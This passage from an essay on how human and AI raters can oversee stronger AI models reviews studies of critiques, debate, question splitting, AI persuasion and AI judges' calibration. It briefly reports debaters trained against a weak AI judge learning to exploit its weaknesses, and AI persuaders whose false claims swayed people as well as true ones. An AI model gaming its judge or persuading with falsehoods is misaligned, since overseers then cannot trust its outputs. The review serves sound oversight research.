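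Most of the benefit of showing a rater critiques of an answer comes from her ability to tell a good objection from a bad one. If a critique of an answer about the liver names an enzyme she has never heard of, she may be no better able to judge the critique than the answer.

It is also unclear whether critics will keep up as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticize.

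Advice on how to check an answer may help less than an objection to a particular claim. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had two groups read long answers from a version of GPT-4 and research them online. One group also got guidance from the same model on how to check its claims, but did no better overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

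### Splitting a question into parts

The question about the two medicines could be split into three smaller ones: which enzymes break down each drug, whether either drug blocks an enzyme the other needs, and whether the effect matters at normal doses. The rater can look these up one at a time. But she also has to judge whether they cover the whole question and whether the conclusion follows from the answers, which may take more knowledge of pharmacology than answering any one of them.

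Small errors also add up. If she judges each part correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, she will judge every part correctly 77 percent of the time when there are five parts, but only 36 percent of the time when there are twenty.

People can do some of this splitting themselves by questioning a chatbot. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. Bowman's team thought it had helped to ask for specific facts first and to present each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Perhaps people did well by answering when they knew and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. Harder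 questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the reanalysis doesn't show that questioning the model did harm.

Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people the same advice on questioning. Each person also got four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the model was right most of the time. Its original answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

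Participants were right 55 percent of the time before talking to the model and 71 percent afterwards. Anyone who had accepted all the model's original answers would have scored 75 percent. The chance of a bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

Participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of those 72, they had drawn out a contradiction or worked out the answer from the model's replies. In another 20, the model's replies simply supported the right answer this time. Questioning can expose errors, but in this experiment it did so too rarely to make up for the correct answers that participants rejected.

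### Debate between two models

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers while a person or a weaker model judges. Each model can point out flaws in the other's argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The debate would also give the judge the rebuttals that Goldman wanted a novice to compare. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

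Experiments on debate before 2025 had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Short debates didn't help judges in a 2022 study by Parrish and colleagues. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about Covid-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 percent, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3 percent.

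Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people and asked them about little-known developments in science and technology. About half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate or questioned a single adviser, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The group sizes in the table come from the reported percentages.

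| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Carro and colleagues emphasize the first group, the only one of the three with a statistically significant gain on its own. But that group started well below 50 percent, so regression to the mean may explain part of its improvement. The combined gain for all three groups, about 10 points, is probably a better estimate of debate's effect, and it still left about four in ten judgments wrong.

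A fifth group read a debate on one claim and then judged a different claim about the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

Group discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Combining separate judgments worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by the person's confidence, 65 percent of the group decisions were right. Judgments made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent overall, but keeping only those meant discarding nearly three-quarters of the judgments.

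Recchia and colleagues tested something like a one-round debate by showing half of their participants the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. These participants were right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that saw both arguments did significantly better on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. That group's stated confidence had a worse Brier score than the other group's, so seeing both sides didn't make them better judges of their own answers.

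Neither experiment used models trained to win debates against human judges. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work by Wells and colleagues in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy on mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### AI persuasion

Debate would be of little use if a skilled model could win with either answer. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, preprint, June 2026, since revised). In most of the experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again.

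The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Many of the debaters came back for coaching that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did.

That gap disappeared when the researchers held the AI to the length and speed of the debaters' messages. Without this limit, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The limit cut the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The kinds of persuader that made more claims also tended to change opinions more, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of false claims was barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader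 had made things up.

These results are a reason to worry about raters who hear only one side. They are much weaker evidence against debate, because nobody argued against the persuader. The listeners were also giving opinions on policy questions, on which they might reasonably disagree, and had no reason to treat the conversation as a test of accuracy. In a debate between two copies of one model, neither side has the advantage that the AI had over people.

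But if judges can't recognize false claims, debate depends on the opponent refuting them in a way the judge can check. A word limit may help the dishonest debater, since a false claim can take one sentence to invent and several to refute. The effect on opinions had mostly faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, but a developer records the rater's choice straight away, before the effect can fade.

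### When checking is easier than producing

When raters can't judge a whole answer, critiques, debate and splitting the answer into parts let them judge something smaller, such as whether an objection is right, whether a rebuttal works, or whether one part is true. These methods help only if such checks take less skill than producing a good answer. According to the dual-burden account, judging an answer takes the same knowledge as producing one, so the methods would help little. How much they help depends on the kind of answer.

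Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone who can multiply can check that 83 × 97 works. A computer can likewise check every step of a proof written in a formal language, even if the rater could never have found the proof. She only has to make sure that it proves the statement she wanted. Proofs in ordinary prose are harder to check. A reader who doesn't realize that a step needs justifying won't notice that the justification is missing, which is the difficulty Kruger and Dunning described.

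Running a program takes much less skill than writing it, so tests can reveal errors that the rater couldn't have found by reading the code. But tests cover only the inputs someone tries. If a program fails on one input in twenty, four randomly chosen tests will all pass 81 percent of the time. A rater could choose better tests if she knew where such programs tend to fail, but knowing that takes some of the programmer's skill.

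The dual-burden account fits essays best. A rater can check the dates and quotations in an essay about the causes of a war, but she has to know the most important evidence to notice that the writer has ignored it. A critique might tell her what is missing, but she would still have to decide how much it matters, which no test can do for her.

One documented dangerous interaction is enough to refute the answer that the two medicines are safe together, and the rater can look it up once someone names it. She has no equally quick way to confirm that no such interaction exists. A good critic could therefore help her reject a false claim that the medicines are safe more easily than trust a true one.

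### AI judges and automatic checks

A developer can also replace the human rater with a proof checker, a test suite or an AI judge. Proof checkers and test suites can't be overconfident, but they check only what they were built to check. AI judges can also assess essays and medical advice, and may have more relevant knowledge than the rater. In the Covid-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5 percent of the time with debate, compared with 70.1 percent for the human judges. As with a human rater, the developer still needs to know whether an AI judge is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

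*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports a test of six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. The models gave a confidence score from 0 to 1 with each answer. The weaker models overestimated their accuracy most, and overestimation was also greatest in rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog.

Regression to the mean can produce this pattern in models as well as in people, and the researchers accept that the effect may be purely statistical. They also asked models which of two questions they were more confident about, and turned the choices into scores with methods used to rate chess players and gamers. But they rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50 percent chance of being right. Comparing the scores with accuracy therefore can't show whether a model is overconfident.

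The correlations are even harder to interpret. One table links overestimation to higher performance, the opposite of the main finding, but it measures overestimation as stated confidence minus the chess-style score, without using accuracy. The table also gives identical results for the 37 languages and the six models, including a p-value of about two in a hundred million. Six models are far too few to produce a p-value that small, so at least the results for the models must be wrong. The safest conclusion is that these models, which are now old, were too confident where they were least accurate.

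Those models were answering questions themselves, while a judge has to assess someone else's answer. Carro and colleagues tested AI judges on the same kind of debate as their human participants. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent after a debate, which could be chance, and from 84 to 77 percent after a conversation with a single adviser, which was statistically significant. Both models started out far more accurate than the people, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse.

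In the same 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and instructed some to hold a false belief about the topic. Among judges who were in the minority after the debate, those with the correct belief reported an average confidence of 81.5 out of 100, and those with the false belief reported 78.7. A gap of about 3 points would hardly help a developer find the errors. However, the researchers had planted these errors, and a model may be less confident in its ordinary mistakes.

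When the panels of three discussed the question, outvoted judges gave up a correct answer 26 percent of the time and a wrong one 18 percent. In panels that mixed different models, outvoted judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer, most clearly in panels of seven. This fits Goldman's point about agreement, since copies of one model are poor checks on each other. Wu found that some AI judges will also accept a false claim about which answer they chose.

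Better judges may not solve the problem for long if the systems they supervise also improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 comparison of four kinds of oversight game. For a given gap in ability between supervisor and system, debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the system grew stronger.

People still set the standard that developers measure AI judges against. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements in their experiments by hand. The reference answers for testing an AI judge on medicines come from pharmacists and clinical studies. Someone also has to decide whether "safe" means safe for a healthy adult or for a patient with liver disease, because a judge may be accurate for only one of them. On matters of taste, users' preferences are the standard, so an AI judge that scores an answer as warm is wrong if users find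 it cold.
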